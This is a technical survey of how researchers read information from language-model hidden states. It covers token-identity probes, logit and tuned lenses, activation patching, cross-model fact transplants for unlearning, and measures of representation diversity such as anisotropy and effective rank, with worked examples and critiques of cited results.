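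Feucht and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to predict the token three, two and one positions back, the current token and the next token. They used a separate probe for each of these five targets at each of 34 depths, from the embeddings to the final output, for a total of 170 probes per model. On ordinary text in Llama-2-7b, accuracy for the current and previous tokens declined gradually with depth, while accuracy for the next token rose.

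### The sharp loss at the end of words and names

Feucht and colleagues, however, found that at the last token of names such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy for both the current token and the ones before it dropped sharply in the early layers. They tested the probes on factual prompts that the models completed correctly, 5,063 for Llama-2-7b and 5,495 for Llama-3-8b. The drop was much weaker at the first and middle tokens of names and did not appear at the other tokens in the prompts.

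The same happened at the last token of words that the tokeniser splits. Llama-2-7b receives "northeastern" as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means anything close to the word. Feucht and colleagues tested more than 80,000 such words from Wikipedia. With single-token names, however, the token before the name remained readable almost 100% of the time.

The drop in accuracy does not seem to come from the probes having seen too few names in training, because that should also have lowered accuracy at the first and middle tokens, and it did not. Sequences from names and from other text were also about equally rare in the training data, with a median count of zero for both. The effect remained after the few common sequences were removed.

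They explain this by proposing that the model has an "implicit vocabulary" of words, names and fixed expressions. In their account, early layers recognise a group of tokens and, at its last position, replace information about the individual tokens with a representation of the whole group.

To extract this vocabulary, they gave each sequence of n tokens a score ψ. Let δ(t, i) be the probability that the probe at position t gives to the token i places away, measured at layer 1, minus the same probability at layer 9. A positive δ means that the token became harder to read. If the sequence ends at position q, then

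ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ ± δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

where the sum runs over every position t in the sequence and over i = −1 and −2. The sign is plus if the token being read lies inside the sequence and minus if it comes before it.

The results support the explanation only weakly. In 500 Wikipedia articles, 44.9% of the sequences the method extracted from Llama-2-7b were split words or names, but the method found only 1.6% of the split words in the text. For Llama-3-8b, just 5% of the extracted sequences were split words or names. Feucht and colleagues point out that this model's vocabulary is four times as large as Llama-2-7b's and that its sequences include longer expressions such as "gold medalists".

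High scores also require more than a loss of token information inside the sequence. A three-token sequence has four terms with a plus sign, which together can contribute at most 4/7, or 0.57, to its score. Seven of the ten top-scoring sequences for Llama-2-7b on one dataset have three tokens, and all seven score above 0.59. The tokens before these sequences must therefore have become easier to read between layers 1 and 9, perhaps because attention was still bringing in information about them.

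### Are the pieces replaced or removed?

Other experiments show more directly that a representation of the whole word forms at its last token. Li and Subramani also probed the state at the last piece of split words. In Russian text, a linear probe on the embeddings of Qwen2.5-7B identified only 31.5% of lexemes, because many words share the same last piece. A quarter of the way up the model, accuracy reached 96.0%. In German, it rose from 48.0% to 94.2%.

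*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports a similar effect when the input is split into single characters. Comparing the hidden states with the model's input embeddings revealed a substantial share of the original whole-word tokens in every model tested. *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, which used interventions on the model's internal states, also found that the model joins word pieces mainly in early layers.

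These results don't show that the token information is lost. Any decoder that has the tokeniser's split of "northeastern" can recover its four tokens from a representation of the whole word. A linear probe might have to learn the mapping from word to tokens separately for each word, and most of the tested words and names never appeared in the probe's training text. If the model encodes ordinary sequences token by token but gives familiar words their own directions, the probe would fail on those words even with all the information intact.

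Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, used the language model itself as the decoder. They fed the hidden state at the last token of a name back into the model in place of an input embedding, and added one learned vector that prompts the model to write out the name. With no other context, the best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, and states from middle layers worked best.

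Some of this comes from what the model learned about names in training. In Microsoft's Phi-2, the embedding of the last token alone was enough to produce 33% of the names, before any layer had added information about the earlier tokens. Using middle-layer states raised this to 64%. When Morand and colleagues trained the same method on arbitrary three-token sequences from the same texts, Phi-2 reproduced only 9% of them.

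This suggests that models store familiar names as units from which the tokens can be recovered. Success depended mainly on how often a name appeared in a large body of training text, and less on how many tokens it had. For rare names, the method often could not reproduce the earlier tokens from the last state. When Morand and colleagues also gave Phi-2 the original text, it reproduced 93% of names, because attention could copy the tokens from their own positions.

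The comparison with Feucht and colleagues is indirect because Morand and colleagues tested Pythia and Phi models, not Llama. A direct test would apply both decoders to the same hidden states.

### The profile in recent models

Rizwan and colleagues trained their probes on Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each with and without instruction tuning, and on two text-embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B. They typically used no more than 3,000 training sequences, each 50 tokens long and taken from Wikipedia.

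In their results, accuracy is high in the first layers, reaches its lowest point around the middle of the model, partly recovers, and falls again near the output. The low stretch lies at roughly 40–60% of the depth, where the states of a prompt also fill the fewest directions. Rizwan and colleagues present the accuracies as curves, but Li and Subramani's tables give figures for similar models. The table shows how often their linear probe identified the lexeme in English text:

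| Model | Embeddings | 25% depth | 50% depth | 75% depth | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 85.8% | 77.3% | 66.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 90.6% | 82.7% | 73.7% | 69.0% | 60.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 98.0% | 92.8% | 86.5% | 82.9% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 86.4% | 79.4% | 79.6% | 81.6% | 74.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 83.2% | 88.3% | 75.5% | 80.8% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6% | 95.2% | 76.9% | 80.8% | 78.1% |
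| Gemma-2-2B | 94.4% | 81.7% | 69.4% | 79.2% | 72.8% |

In the newer next-token models, from Llama-3-8B down, accuracy dips and then partly recovers, although both changes are small in Llama-3-8B. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-6.9B, accuracy only falls, as in the next-token model of Voita and colleagues. The dip is therefore common in recent models, but next-token training alone does not produce it. BERT's accuracy does not recover in the top layers either, possibly because the non-linear layer in its output head helps rebuild the token.

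These figures are for lexemes of nouns, verbs and adjectives, so they can't be compared directly with token accuracies. Rare words caused most of the errors, which means the averages also depend on how common the test words are.

Instruction tuning made little difference in Li and Subramani's data. At half depth, for example, linear accuracy was 79.6% for Llama-3-8B and 81.2% for its instruction-tuned version.

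The wording of a text can still affect the states in the middle layers, even though tokens are hard to read there. Rizwan and colleagues compared sentences with a paraphrase and with a distractor that uses nearly the same words but means something else, such as a caption with "open" pizza boxes changed to "closed". The distractor was most often too close to the original in the layers where tokens were hardest to read. Two sentences can have similar states because they share words, even if a probe cannot identify each word exactly.

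In two Gemma 3 models, a linear probe for the senses of ambiguous words showed a similar dip, doing worse at middle depths and partly recovering later. But some properties stay easy to read throughout. In Gemma-2-2B at half depth, Li and Subramani's linear probe identified a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, 96.3% of the time, compared with 69.4% for its lexeme. Part of this gap may be because there are only a few inflections to choose from but thousands of lexemes.

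### What a fall in accuracy can mean

A probe can lose accuracy because the token's representation has been rotated, changed into a form the probe cannot decode, or erased.

Suppose a layer rotates every state, or otherwise multiplies it by an invertible matrix R. A probe trained on the layer below will use the wrong directions, but a new linear probe can recover the same scores. If w · h was the right score before, the vector (R⁻¹)ᵀw gives that score on Rh. Brunner and colleagues saw this difference between old and new probes in BERT. A map trained on layer 1 recovered fewer than 70% of tokens in layers 11 and 12, while a map trained on the last layer recovered 93% there.

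Feucht et al. and Rizwan et al. train a new probe for every layer, so a rotation shared by all tokens cannot explain their results. Rizwan et al. add a penalty to keep the matrix A close to the identity, but with 4,000 coordinates, this penalty would add only about 0.008 nats to the loss for a random rotation. However, the probe still has to learn the rotation from limited data.

**Re-encoding.** A token's representation can also change with context. Suppose a token adds a vector u to the state in half of its contexts and −u in the other half. A linear score w · h then rises in one half and falls in the other, so it cannot reliably detect the token. A non-linear decoder can use the size of the component along u and ignore its sign.

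Li and Subramani trained linear probes and small non-linear ones. Halfway through the layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the linear probe identified 61.0% of lexemes and the non-linear one 90.1%, so most of what the linear probe missed was still in the hidden state. A complicated encoding may explain the gap, but so may a few extremely large coordinates in these layers, which can disturb a linear fit.

Non-linear probes can do worse than linear ones. In the top layer of GPT-2 Small, the non-linear probe identified only 7.5% of lexemes correctly, compared with 53.0% for the linear probe. The non-linear probe's hidden layer had only 64 units, which limited the information it could use, and its training may also have gone wrong. More training data can also improve accuracy. When Brunner and colleagues trained a non-linear probe for layer 11 of BERT on their full training set instead of half of it, accuracy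 rose from 74% to 82%.

Even if a later layer cancels a token's contribution, an injective model's hidden state still determines the token in exact arithmetic, because other parts of the state also depend on that token. In practice, a token is erased when what remains is too faint or too entangled for any realistic decoder to recover it.

An input token can contribute little to a hidden state and still be identifiable from it. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to a state in BERT. The median share of a position's own token fell from 30.6% after the first layer to 10.7% after the last, and at 30% of positions another token contributed more. Yet their linear map still identified 93% of the tokens in the last layer.

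A low score from one probe is weak evidence that token information has been erased, because the information may have been re-encoded in a form the probe can't read. A high score from any properly tested decoder is enough to rule out erasure. Feucht and colleagues used only linear probes, so either erasure or re-encoding could explain the sharp drop in probe scores at the end of words and names.

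## Finding where information sits with lenses and patching

Researchers use lenses and patching to study the prediction a model will make at a position, rather than the input token that probes for token identity try to recover. A lens turns an intermediate state into next-token probabilities. In patching, researchers copy a state from one run of the model into another and check whether the output changes as a result.

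### The logit lens

A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in a post titled *interpreting GPT*. The method applies the model's output head to a state from a lower layer. If U(v) is the row of the output matrix for token v, the score of v at layer l is

sₗ(v) = U(v) · Norm(hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾)

and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. At the top layer this is the model's own prediction. Lower down, the lens leaves out everything the later layers would still add to the state, as if those additions were zero.

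In GPT-2, a model with 48 layers, guesses from the early layers were sometimes nonsense and sometimes words that roughly fitted. By the middle layers, they were often close to the final answer. For example, after "GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", which later layers changed to "oregressive".

The lens's top guess was almost never the input token, even after the first layer, but this does not show that the model had lost the input. In a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, GPT-2 predicted the second "plasma" correctly, although the word reached the top of the lens's ranking only in the last few layers. The model must have kept the word in a form that the lens did not decode.

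Other models give different results. Gemma-2-2B uses the same matrix for its embeddings and its output head. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, applied the logit lens to it and found mostly input tokens up to layer 6, nothing meaningful in the middle layers, and the next token or a close alternative from layer 21 on. The change from input to output came at around layer 17 of 26. GPT-2 also uses one matrix for both, so sharing the matrix does not by itself make the input token visible.

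### Why the logit lens fails

The logit lens would return nonsense if the layers rotated the states, as would a probe used on a layer it wasn't trained on. nostalgebraist gave two reasons why this mostly does not happen in GPT-2. Residual connections make it easy to keep the same coordinates from layer to layer, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither guarantees that a middle layer uses the output head's coordinates.

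Suppose states have two coordinates, and the output vectors are (1, 0) for "Voss" and (−1, 0) for "Mira". A middle layer stores the model's prediction in the second coordinate, as (0, 3) for "Voss" and (0, −3) for "Mira". The logit lens gives both names a score of 0, so each gets a probability of 50%. A lens that first swaps the coordinates turns the "Voss" state into (3, 0) and gives "Voss" a probability of 94%.

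*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports milder forms of this problem in real models. What the later layers add is not zero on average, so the logit lens leaves out a constant that the output head normally receives. The directions in which hidden states vary most also drift with depth, and a few coordinates have very large values at only some layers. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average probabilities from the logit lens differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits, compared with 0.0068 bits between a small and a large Pythia model.

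Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a matrix Aₗ and a constant vector bₗ for each layer:

sₗ(v) = U(v) · Norm(Aₗhᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ + bₗ)

The model and its output matrix stay fixed. Training minimises the average of

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v))

where p is the model's final distribution, q is the lens's distribution and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The target is the model's own output and not the true next token, so the lens gains nothing by predicting better than the model does. If Aₗ is the identity matrix and bₗ is zero, the result is the logit lens.

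The learned lens predicted text better than the logit lens in all the models Belrose and colleagues tested, but this advantage does not hold for every kind of input. *LatentLens* (2026) tested both lenses on the states of image patches fed into language models. The learned lens made 1.8 percentage points more states interpretable than the logit lens in one pair of image and language models, and did worse in the other three pairs.

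### A learned lens in eight models

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained a learned lens for every layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the lenses on 226 million tokens of mixed text and tested them on another 16 million. They measured how often each lens ranked the model's final top prediction first.

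After the first layer, the learned lens ranked the model's final token first, out of a vocabulary of roughly 100,000, at about 20% of positions. The logit lens did so at about 1% of positions in the early layers. The 20% figure comes from the paper's introduction, but its results section gives 28–33% for the same layer. The final token was among the learned lens's top five about twice as often as it was first.

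They then divided the models' layers into three phases. In their interpretation, the first phase sets up a group of candidate tokens, the second raises one candidate above the others, and the third writes that candidate in a form the output head can use.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of depth | 19.8% | 59.0% | 21.2% |
| Final token first in learned lens | 20–35% | rises to about 56% | rises further |
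| Final token first in logit lens | about 1% | 3–10% | 30–50% |
| Effective rank of hidden states | rises to its peak | stable | roughly constant |
| Effective rank of layer additions | rises | peaks | falls in 7 of 8 models |

Effective rank measures how many directions the variation in a set of vectors fills. If the variation is spread equally over ten directions, the effective rank is 10. The detailed results show that in the third phase, the vectors that layers add to the hidden states fill fewer directions and become up to ten times longer. The hidden states themselves fill about as many directions as before, even while the prediction becomes easy to read. The abstract says effective rank concentrates in this phase, but the detailed results show this only for the added vectors. One small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost about 80 dimensions in the second phase. Rizwan and colleagues found that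 the states of a single prompt fill the fewest directions at middle depth, so the result may depend on which states are measured.

Most of the extra layers in deeper models were in the second phase, about nine in ten in Qwen2.5 and about six in ten in OLMo2.

The boundaries between the phases come from the lens, not from the states. Lombardo and colleagues wrote Aₗ as the identity plus a correction Cₗ. A singular value decomposition of Cₗ ranks directions in the state by how strongly Cₗ acts on them, and the top k directions span the "predictive readout subspace". They compared neighbouring layers by averaging the cosines of the angles between their subspaces, so 1 means the subspaces are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. This similarity rises over the early layers, levels off and then falls near the top.

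The subspace only roughly indicates where predictive information sits, because it contains the directions that the lens changes most. It leaves out information that already lies in the output head's coordinates, which needs no correction, but includes any large coordinate that the lens has to suppress. The procedure also partly fixes the number of phases, because it looks for exactly one boundary in each half of the model. The boundaries moved little when Lombardo and colleagues varied k from 1% to 50% of the model's width, which is better evidence for the phases.

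Each layer's addition was nearly at right angles to the state it was added to. Layers could still erase small parts of the state this way. If a ​component of length 1 sits in a state of length 10, the addition that deletes it exactly has a cosine of only −0.1 with the state.

Lombardo and colleagues attribute the logit lens's failure in early layers to superposition of the candidate tokens. The gap between the two lenses shows only that the information is in a form the output head cannot read, and in the example with "Voss" and "Mira", swapping coordinates was enough to cause such a gap. Lombardo and colleagues note that their evidence is correlational and that patching could test their explanation.

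### How much the lens learns by itself

A learned lens can improve on the logit lens without extracting more information from the state. Its constant bₗ can raise the scores of common words, but it is the same for every input, so it carries no information about the text.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, saw this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the layers, removing the constant made the learned lens nearly identical to the logit lens, so the learned lens's advantage there came from the constant, and the matrix had almost no effect.

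Learned lenses' predictions in early layers fit this explanation. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) found that after the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the lens's top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with only 33% of the model's final predictions. Later layers changed about 80% of these common first-layer predictions, and nearly all of those outside the hundred most frequent tokens.

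The lens's 20–33% success after the first layer is therefore weak evidence that the model has already begun to work out its answer. Some of that success comes from predicting common words. The state also still contains the current token, so the lens can predict "Obama" after "Barack", as a transformer with no layers can. A lens that gets only the current token's embedding would be a fairer baseline.

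Gupta and colleagues argue that the early guesses of common tokens reflect what the states contain. When they trained a lens with the token "the" weighted a thousand times less in the loss, "the" was still the second most frequent early guess. They also showed that the average probability the lens gives each token matches the model's own. However, a constant can produce that match without using the state, and a constant that raises other common words may raise "the" with them. Their tests make it unlikely that the loss simply overweights frequent tokens, but they do not separate the state's contribution from the constant's.

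In the middle layers, a constant cannot explain the results. A lens that identifies the final token at 56% of positions must be using information from the context, and since it works on one state at a time, that information must be in the state. This doesn't show that the model uses the information in the same way, a point *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) makes about both probes and learned lenses. It also reports that a probe that scored 0.77–0.83 on states from one prompt scored 0.16–0.73 after a change of prompt, and that padding of the same length also lowered its scores. Fitted decoders can therefore fail on new states for reasons unrelated to the information they are supposed to find.

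Some evidence suggests that learned lenses and models rely on the same features. Belrose and colleagues found the directions in a layer of Pythia 410M that mattered most to the lens, removed them one at a time from the model's states and measured the change in the model's output. The ranking of directions by importance to the lens and the ranking by effect on the model's output had a correlation of 0.89.

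Gurnee and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion with the Jacobian lens. It replaces Aₗ with the average derivative of the top states with respect to the state at layer l, taken over the current and later positions of 1,000 prompts. The matrix therefore captures how the model responds to small changes and is not trained to match the output. Of the three lenses, this one predicted the output worst. But on questions that need an unspoken intermediate step, removing its direction for that step changed the output about twice as much as removing either other lens's direction. The learned lens tended to skip the intermediate step and show the final answer early.

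### Patching one state into another run

Patching avoids the need for a fitted decoder by letting the model's own later layers do the decoding. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the method for two similar prompts with different answers. With the earlier example, the clean prompt could be "Mira Voss thanked Mira", which leads to "Voss", and the corrupted prompt "Mira Holt thanked Mira", which leads to "Holt". The experiment then runs as follows, with invented scores:

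1. Run the clean prompt and save all hidden states. Record D, the score of "Voss" minus the score of "Holt". Say D = 5.
2. Run the corrupted prompt. Now D = −4.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one layer and one position, replace the state with the saved clean one. Let the later layers continue from there. Say D = 3.2.
4. Compute the recovery score

R = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted) = (3.2 + 4) / (5 + 4) = 0.8

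5. Repeat for every layer and position of interest.

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it restored the clean answer completely. In the idealised two-layer model from the start, where the first layer copies each preceding token and the second layer finds the match, the scores would be:

| Patched position | Embeddings | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
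| 2 ("Voss") | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 ("thanked") | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (final "Mira") | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second layer copies the name from position 2 to position 4. The scores show where the prediction depends on the name, but not everywhere the name is present. After layer 1, the state at "thanked" also contains a copy of "Voss", but patching it has no effect because no later head uses that copy for the prediction. After layer 2, the state at position 2 still contains "Voss" but scores 0 because no later layer can use it. After the top layer, the prediction depends only on the state at the last position, so that position always scores 1, whatever the model and the prompt.

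The choice of prompts determines what the method can find. Patching between the "Voss" and "Holt" prompts locates the name to be copied, but it can't show how the model detects the repetition of "Mira", because both prompts repeat it. Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer a corrupted prompt made of real words to one made by adding random noise to the embeddings. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, likewise recommend replacing tokens, and report tentative evidence that some other corruptions make a model behave unusually.

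The choice of measure also affects the result. Adding 2 to a token's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, so Heimersheim and Nanda prefer differences in scores. Score differences can also mislead, because a patch that breaks the model, so that it no longer favours either name, gives D = 0. In the example above, that counts as a recovery of 0.44. Checking the two scores separately reveals the problem.

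### What a high recovery score proves

A score near 1 shows that the clean state at that one place is enough for the later layers to restore the answer, given everything else in the corrupted run. It does not show that the information is stored only there, because two positions may hold copies that the model can use, and patching either could then restore the answer. The same position can also score 1 at several layers in a row, because the residual stream carries the information from layer to layer.

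A low patching score doesn't prove that a state is irrelevant. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring only the head's clean output doesn't bring back "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron's clean output does, because the neuron received both words in the clean run. Patching clean states into a corrupted run therefore finds the neuron but misses the parts that feed it. The reverse experiment, which patches corrupted states into a clean run, tests whether the model depends on a state.

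Gupta and colleagues used patching to check a result from their learned lens, which suggested that Pythia-6.9B first collects the valid answers to a multiple-choice question and only later chooses between them. The researchers took the state at the answer position from a question about sentiment, whose answers are "positive" and "negative", and put it into a run on a question with the options A to D. When they patched an early layer, the model still answered with one of the letters. When they patched a layer past a certain depth, it answered "positive" or "negative". The lens predicted the depth of this change well in three of four models, but not in Llama3-8B, where it ranked "neutral" among the top words although that was not an option.

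### Transplanting a fact between two models

A patch can also come from a different model. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) used such patches to find the layer at which a fact becomes available in a single state. Their aim was unlearning, or removing particular knowledge from a trained model.

They started with Llama-3.1-8B and TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They trained one copy of the model on the full set and another, which they call the oracle, on all but 5% of it, so the oracle had no exposure to the facts in the missing part. They then gave both copies a question from that part and its answer up to some token, and tested whether the oracle could produce the next token.

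On its own, the oracle got 61% of these tokens right, because many words in an answer follow from the question or from ordinary grammar. When Kim and colleagues replaced the oracle's state at the last position with the fully trained model's state at the same layer, the oracle got 100% right. The oracle's weights do not contain the missing facts, so the improvement had to come from that one vector.

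Success near the top would not be surprising, since little more than the output head remains and both copies come from the same original model. The informative result is how early the transplant works. For each token t, Kim and colleagues define a boundary as the earliest layer from which the transplant succeeds at every layer up to the top:

ℓ* = min{ℓ : the oracle, given hₖ, outputs t for all k ≥ ℓ}

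Among the tokens that the oracle could not predict alone, the boundary varied widely. Lens results also vary by token. In Pythia-6.9B, words such as "the" first reached the top of the learned lens's ranking at around layer 5 on average, compared with nearly layer 20 for nouns and verbs. For factual answers of three tokens, Gupta and colleagues found that the first token appeared at around layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12. The depth at which a state contains the prediction therefore depends on the token and its context, and an average over many tokens can hide most of the variation.

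At the boundary, one vector is enough to supply the missing fact, but the oracle still has the states of the question at all earlier positions and can use them for everything both models have learned. A transplant below the boundary can fail even if the first model has already retrieved the fact, because the fact may be in the state at another position, such as the end of the author's name, and reach the last position only through attention in a later layer. This is why the last position scores 0 after the first layer in the table for "Mira Voss thanked Mira".

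The transplant also tests lenses independently. Kim and colleagues checked how well each lens's score for the correct token separated states at or above the boundary from states below it. The logit lens did better than the learned lens and the Jacobian lens. Kim and colleagues suspect the other two pick out the token before the model has finished forming it. A lens that decodes more can thus be worse at showing when the prediction is ready for the model's own later layers. The learned lens may also have had too little training in this comparison, since Kim and colleagues report its computing requirements for only 1,000 prompts, whereas Belrose and colleagues used about 65 million tokens.

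The logit lens was accurate enough to be useful for unlearning. Kim and colleagues used it to estimate the boundary layer for each token, and trained the model to remove the token's output direction from the hidden state at that layer. This worked better than using any single layer for all tokens, and the results were worse when the change was made at an earlier or later layer than the estimated boundary.

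## Measuring how alike token representations are

Measures of diversity describe only how a set of hidden states is arranged in space, whereas probes, lenses and patches each test for a particular piece of information, such as the current token or the model's answer. Researchers use diversity measures to show that states "collapse" at some depth, but two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same states, and none directly shows what a decoder could recover.

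### Four states, four measures

Suppose four tokens have the hidden states

hᵢ = 10m + eᵢ, for i = 1 to 4

where m and the four vectors eᵢ have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another. The part 10m is common to all four states, and eᵢ belongs to token i alone. A linear reader can tell the tokens apart perfectly, because eᵢ · h is 1 for token i and 0 for the other three.

Average cosine similarity is the mean cosine of the angle between pairs of states. Any two states here have a dot product of 100, and each has length √101, so every cosine is 100/101, or about 0.990. Average pairwise distance is the mean length of hᵢ − hⱼ. Subtraction cancels the part the states share, so every distance is √2, or about 1.41.

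The other two measures use the Gram matrix, a table of the dot products between all pairs of states. Its eigenvalues show how the total squared length of the states divides among a set of perpendicular directions. For the four states they are 401, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 404. Dividing each eigenvalue by the sum gives the shares pⱼ. The top share is 401/404, or 0.993, and the effective rank is

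exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ) = 1.05

By this count the states fill barely more than one direction.

Centring subtracts the average state, which consists of 10m and a quarter of each eᵢ. The eigenvalues are then 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the effective rank is 3, the highest possible value for four vectors that sum to zero. The last column of the table shows what happens to the original states if h₂ becomes identical to h₁, so that no decoder can separate those two tokens:

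| Measure | Original states | After centring | Original states with h₂ = h₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity | 0.990 | −0.333 | 0.992 |
| Average pairwise distance | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.18 |
| Share of the top eigenvalue | 0.993 | 0.333 | 0.994 |
| Effective rank | 1.05 | 3 | 1.04 |

Three of the four measures hardly change when a distinction is lost completely, because the part that all the states share is much larger than the differences between them. The fourth, the smallest pairwise distance, which Nikolaou and colleagues used in their search for collisions, drops to zero. If the states are centred first, the same loss lowers the effective rank from 3 to 1.96.

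Distance has its own weaknesses. Doubling every state doubles the distances, although normalisation cancels the change before the next layer. Distance also weights all directions equally, whether or not they carry information. If each of the four states gains a random vector of length 5 in a new direction of its own, the average distance rises to 7.2, the average cosine falls to 0.79 and the effective rank rises to 1.82. All the measures indicate an increase in diversity, although only noise was added.

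Papers also define effective rank in two ways. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, calculate the entropy from the eigenvalues, as above. The original definition, by Roy and Vetterli (2007), uses the singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues. Taking square roots makes the shares more equal, so the original version can never be the smaller of the two. For the four states, it gives 1.70 and the eigenvalue version gives 1.05. Skean and colleagues mistakenly state that the original version can never be the larger.

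The results also depend on which states are compared. Skean and colleagues calculate a "prompt entropy" from the states of all tokens in one prompt, and a "dataset entropy" from the average state of each of many prompts. The two can differ because a model could give the tokens within each prompt similar states and still keep different prompts far apart. Effective rank also can't exceed the number of states, so values from short and long prompts are not directly comparable.

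### What centring fixes in advance

A low average cosine after centring may seem to show that the states are well separated. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, shows that centring alone produces it. K centred vectors v₁ to v_K sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero too:

0 = Σ ‖vₖ‖² + Σ vⱼ · vₖ, where the second sum runs over all pairs with j ≠ k

If all the vectors have the same length r, the first sum is Kr² and the second is K(K − 1)r² times the average cosine. The average cosine must therefore be

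−1/(K − 1)

This is −1/3 for the four states, as in the table, and about −0.001 for 1,000 vectors. If the lengths differ, the identity determines the average dot product instead.

The vectors v, v, −v and −v also have an average cosine of −1/3, but they consist of two pairs of identical states and span only one dimension, whereas the centred example has four distinct states that span three. Effective rank and the spread of the individual cosines differ between the two cases.

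Abrahao made this mistake in an earlier version of the same work, treating an average near −1/(K − 1) as evidence that groups of states form a regular arrangement, which is one of the signs of neural collapse. Abrahao withdraws that evidence in the new version.

### Anisotropy and its artefacts

The debate over how similar hidden states are began with measurements of their average cosine similarity. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared the states of randomly chosen words from different sentences in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. If the states pointed equally in all directions, the average cosine would be near 0. In the 12-layer GPT-2, it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in the last layer. Researchers call vectors that favor some directions in this way anisotropic, and often describe them as lying in a narrow cone.

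Ethayarajh recognised that a cosine has to be judged against the average for random words. If a word's states in different contexts have an average cosine of 0.95 but those of random words average 0.99, the word's states are less alike than those of unrelated words, so the 0.95 doesn't show that context matters little. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random-word average from each similarity score. After this, the states of the same word in different contexts became less alike in the higher layers of all three models.

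Around the same time, Gao and colleagues (2019) described a similar cone among learned token embeddings and named it the "representation degeneration problem", according to *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021). That paper traces the cone to rare tokens, because freezing their embeddings during training reduced the problem for the whole vocabulary. This result concerns the embedding table and does not by itself explain what later layers do to hidden states.

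Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that most of the similarity between hidden states came from a few coordinates. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Across 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, three of the 768 coordinates in GPT-2's last layer accounted for 97% of the average cosine similarity. In two layers of another model, XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for at least 99%.

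In XLNet's last layer, this coordinate averaged 180, while the other 767 averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. Those 767 coordinates together form a vector of length about 21. If the large coordinate were constant, two states that were unrelated in all the others would still look nearly identical, with a cosine of about 180²/(180² + 21²), or 0.99.

Timkey and van Schijndel found that the dominant coordinates determined which pairs looked most similar, whereas a constant coordinate would raise all cosines together and leave their ranking mostly intact. After they removed three coordinates from the last layer of GPT-2, the new cosines explained only 23% of the variance in the old ones. In layer 11 of BERT, the new cosines explained only 5% after they removed one coordinate.

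Timkey and van Schijndel set each coordinate to zero in turn in the last four layers and measured how much the models' predictions changed. The coordinates that dominated the cosines did not affect the predictions to the same degree, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer. To correct the cosines, they standardised the states by subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Cosines then agreed better with human judgements of word similarity, and the apparent loss of quality in the top layers disappeared.

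### Massive activations

XLNet's large coordinate had a high average over all tokens. In newer models, a few coordinates can reach extreme values at only a few positions, usually the first token or a delimiter such as a full stop. These extreme values, called massive activations, distort measures of diversity differently from XLNet's large coordinate.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace how they arise in models of the Llama and Qwen families:

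1. The first token can attend only to itself. Early attention blocks therefore apply the same fixed linear map to it in every prompt, which turns its state towards a particular direction s.
2. An early feed-forward block responds to the square of the state's component along s and writes huge values into a few coordinates. In Llama 2 7B this happens in the second of 32 layers.
3. The residual stream carries these values upwards. The middle layers' own additions to the same coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller.
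4. A late block, in layer 31 of Llama 2 7B, adds values of similar size with the opposite sign and cancels them.

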